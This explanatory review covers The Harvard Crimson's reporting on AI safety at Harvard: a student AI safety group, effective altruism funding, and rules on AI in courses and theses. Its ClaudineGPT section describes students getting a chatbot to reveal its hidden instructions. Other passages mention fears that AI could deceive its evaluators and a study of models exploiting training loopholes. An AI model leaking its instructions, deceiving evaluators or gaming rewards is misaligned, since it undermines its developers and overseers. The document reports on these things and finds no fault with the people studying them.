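# The Harvard Crimson's reporting on AI safety and AI policy at Harvard

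## The newspaper and its 2023 reports on Harvard's AI safety students

The Harvard Crimson is the daily newspaper of Harvard University in Cambridge, Massachusetts, run by undergraduate volunteers. It began in 1873 as The Magenta and took its current name two years later. Since 2023 its reporters have covered AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. They have written about a student group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, the rules for AI in Harvard courses, and professors' views of AI risk and ties to AI companies. They have also covered effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Two reports from 2023 cover the student group. The first, from March, is a profile, and the second, from October, describes a quarrel over a chatbot.

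### How the paper separates news from opinion

*Journalism on Campus* (Allison, 2019), a student's post for Harvard College's website, describes The Crimson as independent and produced entirely by students. Any undergraduate at the College may try out for one of its ten boards, which include News, Editorial and Magazine, according to The Harvard Crimson's *About*. A reporter on an AI story may therefore take the same computer science classes as the people in the story.

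News reports carry the names of staff writers, who are supposed to keep their own opinions out. The magazine, *Fifteen Minutes*, comes out weekly online and monthly in print. Its features are also reported, but they are longer and leave more room for scenes and the writer's own framing. The opinion section has its own board, which works independently of the newsroom. As The Harvard Crimson's *The Editorial Board* explains, members meet three times a week to vote on a shared position, and the majority's view is published as an unsigned staff editorial. Members who lose the vote can sometimes publish a dissent. An op-ed gives only the views of the one to three people who sign it. The board rejects op-eds written by organisations and signed op-eds that only restate an organisation's mission, so a student group that wants to argue its case there needs named members to make an argument of their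 own.

Editors who give opinions and vote at Editorial Board meetings take no part in reporting on similar topics. The Harvard Crimson prints this rule with its staff editorials, including *The Rules We Live By*, a 2019 defence of the board's principles, and *Harvard Must Hire for Expertise Over Morals*, published on 30 November 2026. An older statement by The Harvard Crimson (2006) also barred editors who had written a news story on an issue from discussing, voting on or writing staff editorials about it.

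The rule applies to individual editors topic by topic, so someone who reports on AI can still vote on housing. The printed note does not define "similar", so it is a matter of judgement whether, for example, writing a story about AI safety students disqualifies an editor from voting on ChatGPT in coursework. The separation is also less complete at the top, because under the 2006 statement the paper's president shares the final say on staff opinion with the editorial chairs. Still, the rule means that readers should not take the two 2023 reports as the Editorial Board's view of AI safety, or the reverse.

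### The AI Safety Student Team

Students founded the group in the spring of 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST). By October 2023 it had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The Crimson did not explain the name change in either article.

The AI Safety Student Team's *Our Mission* describes several ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Malicious users could design chemical or biological weapons with it. People could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer events. An AI could also acquire its own goals during training and turn against humanity. The team believes commercial and geopolitical competition makes all of these outcomes harder to prevent.

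Much of the AI Safety Student Team's activity is reading. It offers a semester-long introduction to technical research on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and goal misgeneralisation (when a system learns an aim that fits its training but goes wrong in new conditions). A second reading group covers AI policy. The programme was still running in 2026, and the team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* invited applications for that spring, including from non-students.

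Members also do research. In *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), the AI Safety Student Team counted more than 24 technical papers and governance works that its members had released since 1 June of that year. One member, Rowan Wang, contributed to a method that interrupts a language model when harmful content begins to form in its internal activity. Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper arguing that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot properly judge its safety. Two of the group's leaders surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates and found that 40% thought extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The count of more than 24 works somewhat overstates the group's safety research, because it includes three papers on medical imaging, which have little connection to catastrophic risk, and work by people who had trained at other universities or had since gone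 to work at AI companies.

AISST's standing at Harvard also grew. The Berkman Klein Center, the university's research centre on the internet and society, ran speaker series on AI governance with AISST in autumn 2024 and spring 2025 (Berkman Klein Center, *Student Leaders In AI*). By September 2025 the centre was introducing AISST to visitors at its open house as a community of technical, law and policy students (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

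### The profile of March 2023

The Crimson profiled the group on 22 March 2023, when it was about a year old and still had its first name. Makanaka Nyandoro's article, *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team Amid Concerns Over Increasingly Powerful AI Models*, reported that the group had grown to 35 students from Harvard and the neighbouring Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with roughly 50 others in its fellowship programme. The students' projects included developing new ways to detect anomalous behaviour by AI and trying to locate the components inside a system that produce a particular behaviour. Nyandoro did not name a paper or give a result from either project.

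Most of the article describes the fears of three members. Alexander Davies, the founder and director, and Max Nadeau, the deputy director, wrote in a joint statement that more powerful systems might learn to deceive and manipulate the people who evaluate them. They added that researchers had made much faster progress in making AI powerful than in understanding it or making it reliable. Even the best systems of the day, they wrote, confidently stated falsehoods, responded maliciously to users and wrote insecure code that the people they were helping did not notice. Nadeau separately described a "race to the bottom" in which economic or military competition pushes organisations to deploy dangerous models early. Stephen Casper, an MIT graduate student, worried that technology would outpace research and governance and give very few people a great deal of power.

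These claims needed different kinds of checking. The complaints about falsehoods and insecure code concerned products that anyone could try in March 2023. Deception of evaluators was a prediction, and Davies and Nadeau worded it as one ("potentially"). AISST member Samuel Marks contributed to a 2024 study, listed in the group's summer account, which found that language models that had learned to exploit loopholes in simple training tasks did so more readily in complex ones. This is evidence of a related tendency, but it does not show the manipulation that Davies and Nadeau had in mind. Nadeau's claim about competition relied on the assertion that many leaders of top AI companies acknowledge extremely high levels of risk. Nyandoro printed this assertion without naming or quoting any of them. It held up well, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence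 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Nyandoro quoted only members of the group. The article quotes no professor who works on AI, no student who had looked into the group and decided not to join, and nobody who thought that talk of catastrophe distracts from other problems. The group had created its introductory curriculum with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, which Nyandoro identified as the company behind ChatGPT. So a person at one of the companies in the race that Nadeau feared had helped design the course that taught new students about the danger. That may be entirely harmless, since people at AI companies did much of the early safety research, but the article includes no comment on it.

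The profile was a short news item about a student club. The paper filed it under College news and student groups, without the "Artificial Intelligence" tag that it gave the October report. The founders had already shared more detail than the profile did. About three months after the group began, one of them described its methods to organisers at other universities and encouraged them to start similar groups. At that point it had a little over 15 active members. Its purpose, by this account, was to get undergraduates into careers in technical AI safety, and the rough test for admission was whether a student was considering one. Members met over dinner on Monday evenings and spent about half the time reading papers in silence, so that everyone would have done the reading. The group had grown out of a full semester of outreach about existential risk, part of the wider effective altruism scene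 at Harvard.

The founders also focused the website and the group's programming on research, with little general talk of existential risk, partly because they expected that emphasis to attract members. Davies's closing comment to Nyandoro, that AI safety is "an interesting technical problem" and perhaps one of the most important of the time, closely matches that approach. There is no reason to think Davies insincere, but the profile repeated the group's preferred description of itself without mentioning that it was partly meant to recruit members. The profile also left out a risk the founders had acknowledged, that some students the group introduced to AI might later help build harmful systems.

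In 2024 a second publication, Harvard Magazine, covered the group in *Strategic Planning*, Nina Pasquini's profile of one member, the chess master Naomi Bashkansky. Pasquini, who had far more space than Nyandoro, visited the group's office near Harvard Square, put the membership at about 60 undergraduate and graduate students, and reported that a philanthropic donor, whom she did not name, paid for the office and operations. The group's career purpose is clear in the profile. Gabriel Wu, by then the director, recalled admitting to Bashkansky that he would probably drift into academia. She told him it was his duty to work on the problem, and he came to plan a career in AI safety.

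Harvard Magazine also quoted someone outside the group, Martin Wattenberg, a professor of computer science. He had worked with Bashkansky and a graduate student on measuring how chatbots gradually stop following their instructions over a conversation, without any sign to the user. Wattenberg said it was valuable to have numbers where people had only had anecdotes. The Crimson profile had neither a concrete result like this nor a senior researcher who vouched for the work. But Wattenberg was a collaborator, and he spoke about the experiment rather than about catastrophe. When Wu said that no Harvard class dealt with AI safety as the group understood it, Pasquini pointed to courses that cover ethical questions about AI. There was little other disagreement, and neither publication included a challenge to the central claim about catastrophic risk.

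### The complaint about ClaudineGPT

In the Crimson's report of 16 October 2023, AISST is the accuser in a dispute about a chatbot. On 29 September, the day of Claudine Gay's inauguration as president of Harvard, the AI group of the Harvard Computer Society (HCS), a student organisation, released ClaudineGPT, a chatbot that imitated Gay, along with a second version called "Slightly Sassier ClaudineGPT". The group had first released the chatbot on April Fool's Day. Joyce Kim and Camilla Martinez reported in *AI Model Based on Harvard President Gay Allegedly Included Instructions Invoking Racist Stereotypes* that AISST emailed the group on inauguration day and asked it to take the chatbot down.

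The complaint concerned the chatbot's hidden instructions, which a developer can write to give a general language model a character. The model receives them before the user's first message, and the user ordinarily never sees them. AISST members got ClaudineGPT to reveal what appeared to be its instructions, which included the sentence "Claudine is always extremely angry and sassy." Chinmay Deshpande, the group's communications director, argued that this portrayal of Gay, Harvard's first Black president, played on stereotypes of Black women. His objection concerned an ordinary, present-day harm, unlike the catastrophes in AISST's mission statement.

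The evidence was indirect. A language model can make up plausible instructions when someone asks for its real ones, so a single output would prove little. Deshpande told Kim and Martinez that the same text had come out in several attempts, which makes invention less likely, and called this "pretty strong evidence". The second version's name also supports the claim, since the makers were using it to advertise sassiness. The reporters did not describe testing the chatbot themselves or seeing the original instructions, and they rightly kept to "alleged". They could have asked an AI researcher outside the dispute how far to trust a chatbot's account of its own instructions. The sentence that AISST recovered does not mention race. The charge of racism rests on who the chatbot was imitating, so a reader can accept the evidence about the wording and still disagree about whether it was racist.

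The makers answered AISST the next day. They called the chatbot satire and a joke, said it was never a serious representation of Gay, and wrote that they had meant no offence. In the passages Kim and Martinez quoted, the makers neither confirmed nor denied the wording of the instructions, and they declined to comment for the article. The board of HCS, the parent organisation, said it had not been directly involved and would conduct an internal review. A Harvard spokesperson said the Dean of Students Office had been in contact with HCS about compliance with university policies. The article is better for having given the accused a chance to reply, as the paper's code of ethics requires.

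The paper added two notes to the report, both dated 16 October. The correction fixed the accuser's name, which an earlier version had given as the "Harvard AI Student Safety Team". The mistake had attached the university's name to AISST, which the correction said Harvard did not recognise as a student group at that time. The Berkman Klein Center's page also puts the words in the wrong order, as "AI Student Safety Team".

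The clarification matters more to the story because it established that the makers did not take the chatbot down in response to AISST's request. They had announced from the start that it would be available "for one day and one day only". Without the clarification, readers could assume the request had worked, since the chatbot was gone by midnight. AISST's email is known to have produced only a reply. It may also have led to the internal review and the contact with the Dean of Students Office, but Kim and Martinez did not report what prompted either.

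The article ends with a much larger demand. Nikola Jurkovic, AISST's deputy director, wrote to the reporters that AI models could cause more harm, intended or not, as they grew more sophisticated, and that Harvard should invest about as much in AI safety research as in all its other AI research combined. Kim and Martinez did not report how much Harvard spent on either, or include a response to the proposal from an administrator or a professor. A rude parody that was online for a day is also weak support for the proposal. The case for it would have to rest on the graver risks that Davies and Nadeau had described in March, which the October report does not go into. Jurkovic, as quoted, did not say which research would count as safety research, so it is hard to tell whether he was asking Harvard to move a large amount of money or a more modest one.

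## The 2023 magazine feature on effective altruism at Harvard

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the profile of the AI safety students, The Crimson's magazine ran a much longer piece about effective altruism (EA), the movement the student group had grown out of. Sophia Scott and Bea Wall-Feng opened *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* with the website of Harvard's undergraduate EA group, which presents EA as an answer to the difficulty of improving the world, and asked whether EA could live up to that. The question was topical because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent donors, had recently lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency company, FTX, collapsed amid allegations of fraud.

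### A class, a dozen interviews and the organisers' own posts

Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on one meeting of the Arete Fellowship, the group's seven-week introductory course. They interviewed about a dozen people, nearly all of them current or former participants in EA at Harvard. They also read the course syllabus, posts on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and the grant records of Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the EA and AI safety work at Harvard.

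Nikola Jurkovic, who was president of the undergraduate EA group before he became deputy director of AISST, declined to let the Crimson's reporters attend a Saturday social on the record. They reconstructed one from a guide to running socials that he had posted on the forum. The guide covers the groceries, the playlist and whether guests should take off their shoes.

The forum was their best source because organisers wrote there for one another. Trevor Levin, co-president of the university-wide EA group, had advised holding retreats early in the semester and including a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing". Jurkovic had written a sample conversation in which small talk about what to study leads to an invitation to a reading group. Scott and Wall-Feng also printed Levin's argument that none of this amounted to tricking people, and that retreats gave them time to move towards values they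 already wanted to live by.

The feature shortened one of Levin's posts in a way that was slightly unfair to him. In *What should we call the Harvard EA office?*, Kaleem (2022) asked the forum to name a planned office in Harvard Square. Levin replied that he did not want "EA" in the name because, "among other reasons", it would invite charges of hypocrisy over a nice central office. The feature drops those three words and starts a new sentence after them, which makes hypocrisy look like his only reason. The rest of the quotation is accurate, including his dig at people who hadn't thought much about what nice offices do for productivity.

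### Global health in the course, AI in the group

Will Nickols, one of the course's two chairs, suggested that the reporters visit in the second week, which was about global health. Three students attended and a fourth came late. They learned that the "counterfactual impact" of an action is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a soup kitchen already has plenty of volunteers, one more changes little. They also learned to judge a problem by its importance, tractability (how much good a given effort does) and neglectedness (how few others are working on it). Then they discussed the top four charities of GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good a donation does. One student favored paying Nigerian caregivers to vaccinate their babies over funding malaria treatment.

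Zazie Huml, one of four board members, remembered the group differently. When Huml joined, it had no major initiative in global health or international development, and only a couple of people worked on animal rights. "It was only focused on longtermism and AI," Huml told Scott and Wall-Feng. Longtermism, which the course reached in week five, is the view that future people count morally as much as people alive now. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, so longtermists give great weight to preventing extinction, and many had come to see AI as its most likely cause.

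Huml's account was one person's view of one semester. Another member later told Huml that the group would support new projects, and Huml went on to lead several, including a study of the sources of lead exposure in poorer countries. But Jurkovic, who said the group tried not to push any particular problem, guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on other problems.

A detail in the grant records that the reporters did not use also supports Huml. Open Philanthropy gave Fiona Pollack, a co-founder of the AI safety team, $75,000 to organise the EA community at Harvard, and filed the grant under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The funder was therefore paying for EA organising at Harvard as a way to prevent catastrophes, not to address malaria or factory farming. This doesn't prove that money caused the tilt Huml noticed, but the funder shared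 the aim of students who wanted to work on AI.

By 2026 the tilt had gone much further elsewhere. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature by students at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a new generation of campus effective altruists who care almost exclusively about AI. It also includes Brian Berkey, a professor at the university's business school who has studied and defended EA for years but thinks there are strong arguments for improving the lives of existing people over creating new people. Scott and Wall-Feng quoted nobody who made that case, and the only professor they interviewed was Joshua Greene, the Harvard group's faculty adviser.

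### The grants and the case for them

Two of the grants in the feature paid for offices. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to rent and refurbish a space for the AI safety team for one year, and $8,875,000 (rounded to $8.9 million in the feature) to lease an office in Harvard Square for five years and refurbish it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading EA organisation, was to run the Harvard Square office for around 50 people at EA-affiliated organisations and related initiatives.

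Pollack told Scott and Wall-Feng that she no longer organised for the EA group. With Open Philanthropy's approval, she had spent about $14,000 of her $75,000 on the AI safety team, including $7,200 on software and most of the rest on lodging for a workshop in Virginia. Alexander Davies, the team's other founder, had a separate grant as a student organiser. He did not say how much it was, but he regarded it as an hourly wage because he had given up other jobs to build the team. Part of another grant paid for a weekend retreat in 2022 at Essex Woods, a venue north of Boston that charged about $5,000 a night. The schedule included workshops, games and a hot tub. Afterwards, the organisers used a feedback form to ask people how uncomfortable the spending had made them.

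Levin defended the spending by comparing it to corporate recruitment. He said that some problems are "much more talent-constrained than money-constrained", and that AI safety is an extreme case, so it makes sense to use money to find people. He had written on the forum that retreats could speed up people's commitment to EA by as much as 100 times. Daniela Shuman, the other chair of the course, said that $1,000 would be well spent if it led five promising students to do AI safety research instead of AI research.

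The premise was plausible in 2022, when very few people worked on AI safety. One student told 34th Street Magazine that he had learned at a summer programme that year that there were only about 100 such researchers in the world. But the defence also depends on the retreats producing researchers who would otherwise have done something else. The fellowship teaches its students to ask this counterfactual question, and Scott and Wall-Feng explained it using the soup kitchen, but they did not apply it to the retreat. Levin guessed that several people had joined EA because of a retreat. Finding out how many did, and what they went on to do, would have tested his argument much better than describing the hot tub.

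Recruitment also has a drawback that Levin's argument leaves out. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, told 34th Street Magazine that she quit partly because she disliked "how instrumental I felt".

Right after giving the venue's price, Scott and Wall-Feng wrote that, according to GiveWell, a $10,000 donation to the charity Malaria Consortium could save five lives. Two nights at Essex Woods would cost about that much. The donation figure works out to $2,000 a life, which is at the low end of GiveWell's estimates. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*, its report on the preventive medicine that the charity distributes, gives a range of about $2,000 to $7,000 per death averted, depending on the location. GiveWell (2023) put the average for all the programmes it recommended at roughly $5,000 and called such figures rough estimates. At $5,000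 a life, the money for the venue would have saved two lives, and at $7,000, one or two.

The reporters may have used an older figure. The Life You Can Save's *Malaria Consortium*, a page from a charity that promotes effective giving, cites a GiveWell estimate of $2,041 per life saved. At that rate, the cost of the retreat would save almost exactly five lives. Five was therefore possible in the cheapest places, but about two would have been a fairer figure. Even two lives are a lot to weigh against a weekend away. The comparison works less well as a charge of hypocrisy, because the organisers saw the retreat as a way to do more good than the malaria medicine would, rather than as a luxury they had earned, and their view depends on the risk from AI.

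### What became of the lease and the funding

According to Levin, the Centre for Effective Altruism had signed the Harvard Square lease and started preparing the office when Open Philanthropy told it that the grant was under review. By March 2023 the centre was trying to sublet the space. Scott and Wall-Feng wrote that the office had "never materialized". Neither organisation answered their questions about the grant.

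Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* records a grant of $7,644,020 the next month, in April 2023, for the lease and refurbishment of the same office. The recipient was the same centre, which had changed its legal name in the meantime, as Open Philanthropy explained in a second record. Neither record shows whether the new grant replaced the first or added to it.

Builders then finished the office. Corgan's *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*, the design firm's account of the project, describes a large café, a podcast studio, a meditation room and materials chosen to a near-vegan standard, all meant to attract students from Harvard and MIT. There is little sign that students ever used it. Ahmid and Michel (2022), in *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office at Harvard Square?*, had announced an opening in the first half of 2023. When a reader asked for news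 in June 2024, Ahmid replied that it "didn't pan out, unfortunately". LoopNet's *The Abbot*, a property listing from October 2024, offers a "brand new" sublease of 16,821 square feet in the building, including a podcast studio. The landlord's page, Regency Centers' *The Abbot*, lists the same area for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre's lease runs until August 2027, according to Cityfeet's *18-24 Brattle St*. The reporters were therefore right that the project was failing, but it went on to cost a good deal more after they reported this.

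AI safety students continued to receive funding, much of it through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local AI safety organisation. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records $550,000 in November 2023 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended another $151,678 to lease the Harvard team an office. Good Ventures also recorded $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the operating costs of AISST and its counterpart at MIT. Open Philanthropy is therefore very probably the unnamed donor in Harvard Magazine's 2024 profile of an AISST member.

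### One in 6,000

Scott and Wall-Feng gave two figures for the danger this money was meant to reduce. The first came from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord for which the EA group ran a reading group. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human values) at one in ten over the next century. The reporters called this a risk of extinction, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which also includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses most of its potential.

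The second figure came from Jurkovic. According to the reporters, he assumed a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and at least a 10% chance of death if it arrived, and concluded that the probability of death by AI "in the next few years" might be around 1 in 6,000. They added that he had not written out the calculation.

Jurkovic's July 2022 comment makes a somewhat different argument. He put a college-age American's chance of dying by suicide in a given year at 1 in 6,000, and gave the same figure for vehicle accidents. He then argued that anyone who sees a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045 would find it hard to put the risk from AI over the next 365 days much below 1 in 6,000. The feature presented this one-year benchmark as an estimate of the risk over several years. Spread over three years, 1 in 6,000 is only 1 in 18,000 a year, so the comparison with suicide and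 car accidents no longer works.

The missing calculation starts with half of 10%, which gives a 5% chance of death from AI by 2045. Spread evenly over the 23 years from 2022, that is about 0.22% a year, or 1 in 460, which is 13 times his benchmark. For the first year's risk to be as low as 1 in 6,000, the chance of such an AI arriving that year would have to be 1 in 600, compared with an average of about 1 in 46 over the period. Most of the risk would therefore have to fall in the later years. That was reasonable to expect in 2022, but even then the first year's risk from AI would be about the same as the risk from car accidents.

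His wording leaves unclear whether the 1 in 6,000 refers to the AI's arrival or to death from it, and only the second reading supports his conclusion. On that reading, the arithmetic mostly supports him, but the inputs are much harder to defend, above all the 10%. Statisticians can count car accidents, but there is no record of superhuman AIs from which to estimate how often they kill people. Scott and Wall-Feng pointed out the missing calculation but did not question the assumptions.

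The feature also missed what was unusual about Jurkovic's comment. The argument was about whether students alive in 2022 would live to middle age, so it didn't depend on concern for future generations. Because the feature had introduced AI safety as an offshoot of longtermism, a reader who rejects longtermism might think they can dismiss the worry about AI too.

### The tone

Much of the feature is wry and fairly affectionate. Scott and Wall-Feng found the two discussion leaders sitting on the stairs in near-darkness, talking about the limits of randomised trials. One leader said he was "in the market for developing more hobbies". A student wandered up wearing two baseball caps. These details make the members likeable and a little absurd. The feature also gives a patient account of Jōsh Mysoré, who loved poetry but planned to study computer science and linguistics because he thought poetry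 would not do people good. He ends by saying that there should be poets after all.

The reporters are cooler towards the people in charge. In the opening scene, Jurkovic is "friendly, but also guarded" and seems to want to make a good impression. When they asked him how the group used its grant money, he said it was not his area of expertise, paused for 15 seconds and answered that "just sometimes we get funding for club activities". In the next paragraph, the reporters reveal the retreat at Essex Woods. They also note that Levin paused while defending the spending to withdraw a sentence, and that Jurkovic hesitated when they asked about demographic imbalances.

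All three pauses follow questions about money or demographics, and they make the speakers look evasive. The first deserves some suspicion, because a president should know roughly what his group spends. In the other two, the speaker may just as well have been trying to be accurate. In Levin's case, the reporters printed the correction along with the slip.

The section on race and gender relied more on association. Scott and Wall-Feng cited a 2020 survey of EA Forum members, 76% of whom were white and 71% male. They described a racist message written in the 1990s by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose ideas shaped longtermism, and his January 2023 apology, which did not rule out genetic differences in cognition between races. They also summarised a *Time* investigation in which seven women reported sexual harassment, coercion or assault in EA circles, particularly around San Francisco. The links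 to Harvard were weak. Four of Bostrom's works were on a reading list, and the organisers agreed that their fellowships attracted more men. The group kept no demographic records, and the reporters said they could not check Nickols's claim that it was no more white and Asian than Harvard as a whole.

These were fair questions for a group that recruited on campus, but nobody in the section describes being treated badly at Harvard, and a reader could easily think that someone had. 34th Street Magazine handled the subject better by finding a young woman who said that instructors and fellow students at an EA-funded summer programme had challenged her views on women until she was in tears. The strongest passage in the Crimson's section is about the course syllabus, which mentioned race only in the week on animal welfare, where it used slavery to introduce the moral neglect of animals. Scott and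 Wall-Feng asked Nickols about this and gave him room to answer. He said that the text did not equate any racial group with animals and was describing how people's moral concern widens over time.

The feature closes with the paperclip thought experiment, in which a factory owner tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it turns everything in the world into paperclips. Scott and Wall-Feng explained it well, including that the AI needs no malice to be dangerous, and then applied it to effective altruism itself. The syllabus warns that AI systems copy human biases and pursue their goals in destructive ways, and the reporters commented that this was less about AI than about systems in general. After the collapse of FTX, they asked what it meant that a group trying to change the world had relied so heavily on the existing distribution of power.

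The paperclip comparison is a clever and partly deserved criticism of EA, but it also lets the feature end without considering whether the students might be right about AI. No researcher from outside the movement assesses the danger in the piece, and by the end the danger has become a metaphor for the people who worry about it. The feature ends with Jurkovic's answer to a question about what he hopes EA will become. He says the goal is to help people make the world better, and adds, "As much as possible," which sounds like the machine's instruction because it comes a few paragraphs after the paperclips.

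## Reporting on the rules for AI in Harvard courses, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, The Crimson asked Harvard's instructors what they were doing about ChatGPT as part of its yearly survey of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), Harvard's largest academic school, which includes the undergraduate Harvard College. Hamid and Schisgall (2023), in *Nearly Half of Surveyed Faculty Pessimistic on AI Impact in Higher Ed*, reported that nearly 57% of respondents had no explicit or written policy on AI in their courses. About 20% banned it and 3% allowed it without restriction. One respondent wrote, "I don't have a plan, and would appreciate guidance."

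The Crimson had emailed 1,310 people and received 386 replies, 152 of them incomplete. Hamid and Schisgall published those numbers, compared the respondents with the faculty's known make-up and said that they had not adjusted for selection bias. Most of the survey's 124 questions were about other things, so it probably didn't attract people with strong feelings about AI in particular. The 57% is therefore a fair estimate of where the faculty stood before anyone had given them guidance.

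### Three model policies

In July 2023, three senior administrators sent Harvard's first university-wide message on AI. It mostly told people to protect confidential data, meaning anything not already public, and to take responsibility for whatever they produced with AI's help. Hamid and Yuan (2023), in *Harvard Releases First Guidelines for ‘Responsible Experimentation with Generative AI Tools’*, noted that the FAS still had no policy on AI and academic integrity.

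The FAS issued its own guidance later that summer. It set no rule for the whole school and instead offered instructors draft wording for three kinds of course policy:

- The "maximally restrictive" policy treats any use of generative AI as academic misconduct. The Harvard Independent, another student paper, has quoted the wording, which forbids the tools "at all stages of the work process".
- The "fully-encouraging" policy invites students to use the tools, provided they cite them.
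- The mixed policy allows some uses and forbids others.

Christopher Stubbs, then the dean of science, told Elias Schisgall of The Harvard Crimson that no single policy would fit every course, and that instructors should tell students "clearly and often" what theirs was. The FAS also discouraged detection software, which Stubbs considered too unreliable. Instructors who adopted the restrictive policy therefore had no dependable way to catch violations, except by changing their assignments. At its information sessions, the school suggested written exams and essays produced in several stages.

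Some students interviewed for *‘Struggling to Keep Up’* (Martinez and Mezitis, 2023) wanted more direction. Dan Purizhansky, a senior, disliked that the university had "just kind of bestowed on the classes" the job of making rules. Another student, whose politics course banned AI except in the early stages of writing, thought strict policies were justified. Logan McCarty, who taught physics and applied mathematics, encouraged students to use AI if they cited it and substantially changed what it produced. These interviews show the range of rules a student could meet in one term, but not how common each kind was.

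### Counting the syllabi

Schisgall checked whether instructors had done what Stubbs asked by reading the available autumn 2023 syllabi in four departments.

| Department | Syllabi read | Without an AI policy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | 51 | 29 | 57% |
| English | 47 | 20 | 43% |
| Molecular and Cellular Biology | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Computer Science | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| All four | 134 | 61 | 46% |

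Some of the computer science courses without a policy were about AI. The reporting was useful because anyone with the syllabi could repeat it, but four departments are not a representative sample of the faculty, and Schisgall did not explain why he chose them. The biology figure is based on nine courses. If two more of them had had policies, it would have been 44% instead of 67%.

Instructors can also explain their AI rules in class, so students may know the rules even when a syllabus has no policy. When Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues surveyed students in April 2024 for *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, only 4% disagreed that they understood the rules on AI in their classes. About 35% worried that classmates would use AI to gain an unfair advantage, so students seem to have been more troubled by rules that nobody could enforce than by unclear rules.

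Three years after Schisgall's count, Sebastian Connolly and Summer Rose did a far larger one for The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026). They reviewed roughly 4,300 syllabi and found that the share with an AI policy had risen from about 40% in 2023–24 to 57% in 2025–26. Schisgall had found a policy in 54% of syllabi in his four departments in autumn 2023, so his count probably made the college look better prepared than it was, although the two reviews may have defined a policy differently.

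The later figure still means that 43% of syllabi had no policy in the third year after the guidance. By then, Stubbs had given up on persuading instructors. At a Harvard symposium covered in TechTarget's *How Harvard is approaching AI in the classroom*, he presented the university's data for autumn 2024 and spring 2025 and said that attempts to make instructors feel obliged to state a policy had "essentially failed".

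Connolly and Rose also found that most of the new policies limited AI use. An opinion piece in The Harvard Independent went further and claimed that most professors paste in the complete ban, but it offered no count. In *Let students use AI to write their papers, says Harvard dean*, Jacobs cites a September 2026 Crimson report by Abigail Gerstein and Amann Mahajan that 35% of social science courses and 27% of arts and humanities courses allowed some use of AI. Many of the other courses may have had no AI policy rather than a ban.

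"Limited" can also cover very different rules. One instructor may forbid AI altogether while another forbids it only for drafting essays. Instructors elsewhere have been moving from outright bans to bans on particular tasks. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* describes a working paper by Chirikov on about 31,000 syllabi, in which policies came to depend on the task. Of the policies that mentioned drafting or revising, 79% banned AI for it. Harvard instructors could be making the same change, but a single total for policies that limit AI would not show it.

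### Theses and the dean's menu

On 25 September 2026, the same day as their syllabus analysis, Connolly and Rose (2026) published *Harvard Departments Split on AI Use in Senior Theses*, a review of the AI rules for the long research projects that about half of Harvard's seniors write. They looked at all 50 concentrations, or majors, reading departmental websites, course pages and handouts, and spoke with more than a dozen department leaders and students.

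Eighteen concentrations restrict AI. Six of them, none in science or engineering, ban it at every stage: Government, Social Studies, Philosophy, History and Literature, Slavic, and Studies of Women, Gender, and Sexuality. Ten of the eighteen allow it for research or data analysis but not for writing. Seventeen other concentrations leave the decision to students and their advisers, and 14 are still working out a policy. The chair of Theater, Dance, and Media declined to comment.

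Thirteen of the 18 humanities concentrations had not settled on a policy, though the division looks strict from that list. Kyler Hoogendoorn-Ecker, who studies in two small literature departments, told Connolly and Rose that such departments hope to settle questions about AI student by student, which he called "not a sustainable system at all".

The review weighs concentrations equally, so Slavic counts for as much as Government. Economics and Government were the two most popular concentrations in The Crimson's survey of the class of 2026, with 16% and 12% of respondents, so their rules affect far more students than most. Government bans AI. Economics permits it for research and analysis but not for writing, and requires an appendix explaining how the student used it. Social Studies and Women, Gender, and Sexuality, two of the six concentrations that ban AI, let students apply for exceptions.

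Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, gave Connolly and Rose a reason for the variety. A thesis is a student's first original research in a discipline, she argued, so the rules should follow what researchers in that discipline do. If senior researchers use AI to analyse data, undergraduates should be able to as well. This principle works well for economics, where students have an established practice to copy. It helps less in departments whose professors disagree about AI, which may be one reason so many humanities concentrations are undecided.

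The review has less on enforcement. Its best evidence is a message from Charles Clavey, who taught a methods course in Social Studies, telling students that AI had written a number of their papers "either partially or entirely". Connolly and Rose did not report how he knew. AI rules are harder to enforce for a thesis than for a term paper because students do nearly all of a thesis unsupervised. The Bok Center, Harvard's teaching centre, now advises instructors that an absolute ban "stated on its own" is neither sensible nor enforceable. Its *AI Syllabus Policies* recommends pairing any restriction with supervised work or a conversation in which students explain what they wrote. A department could do this for theses with an oral examination.

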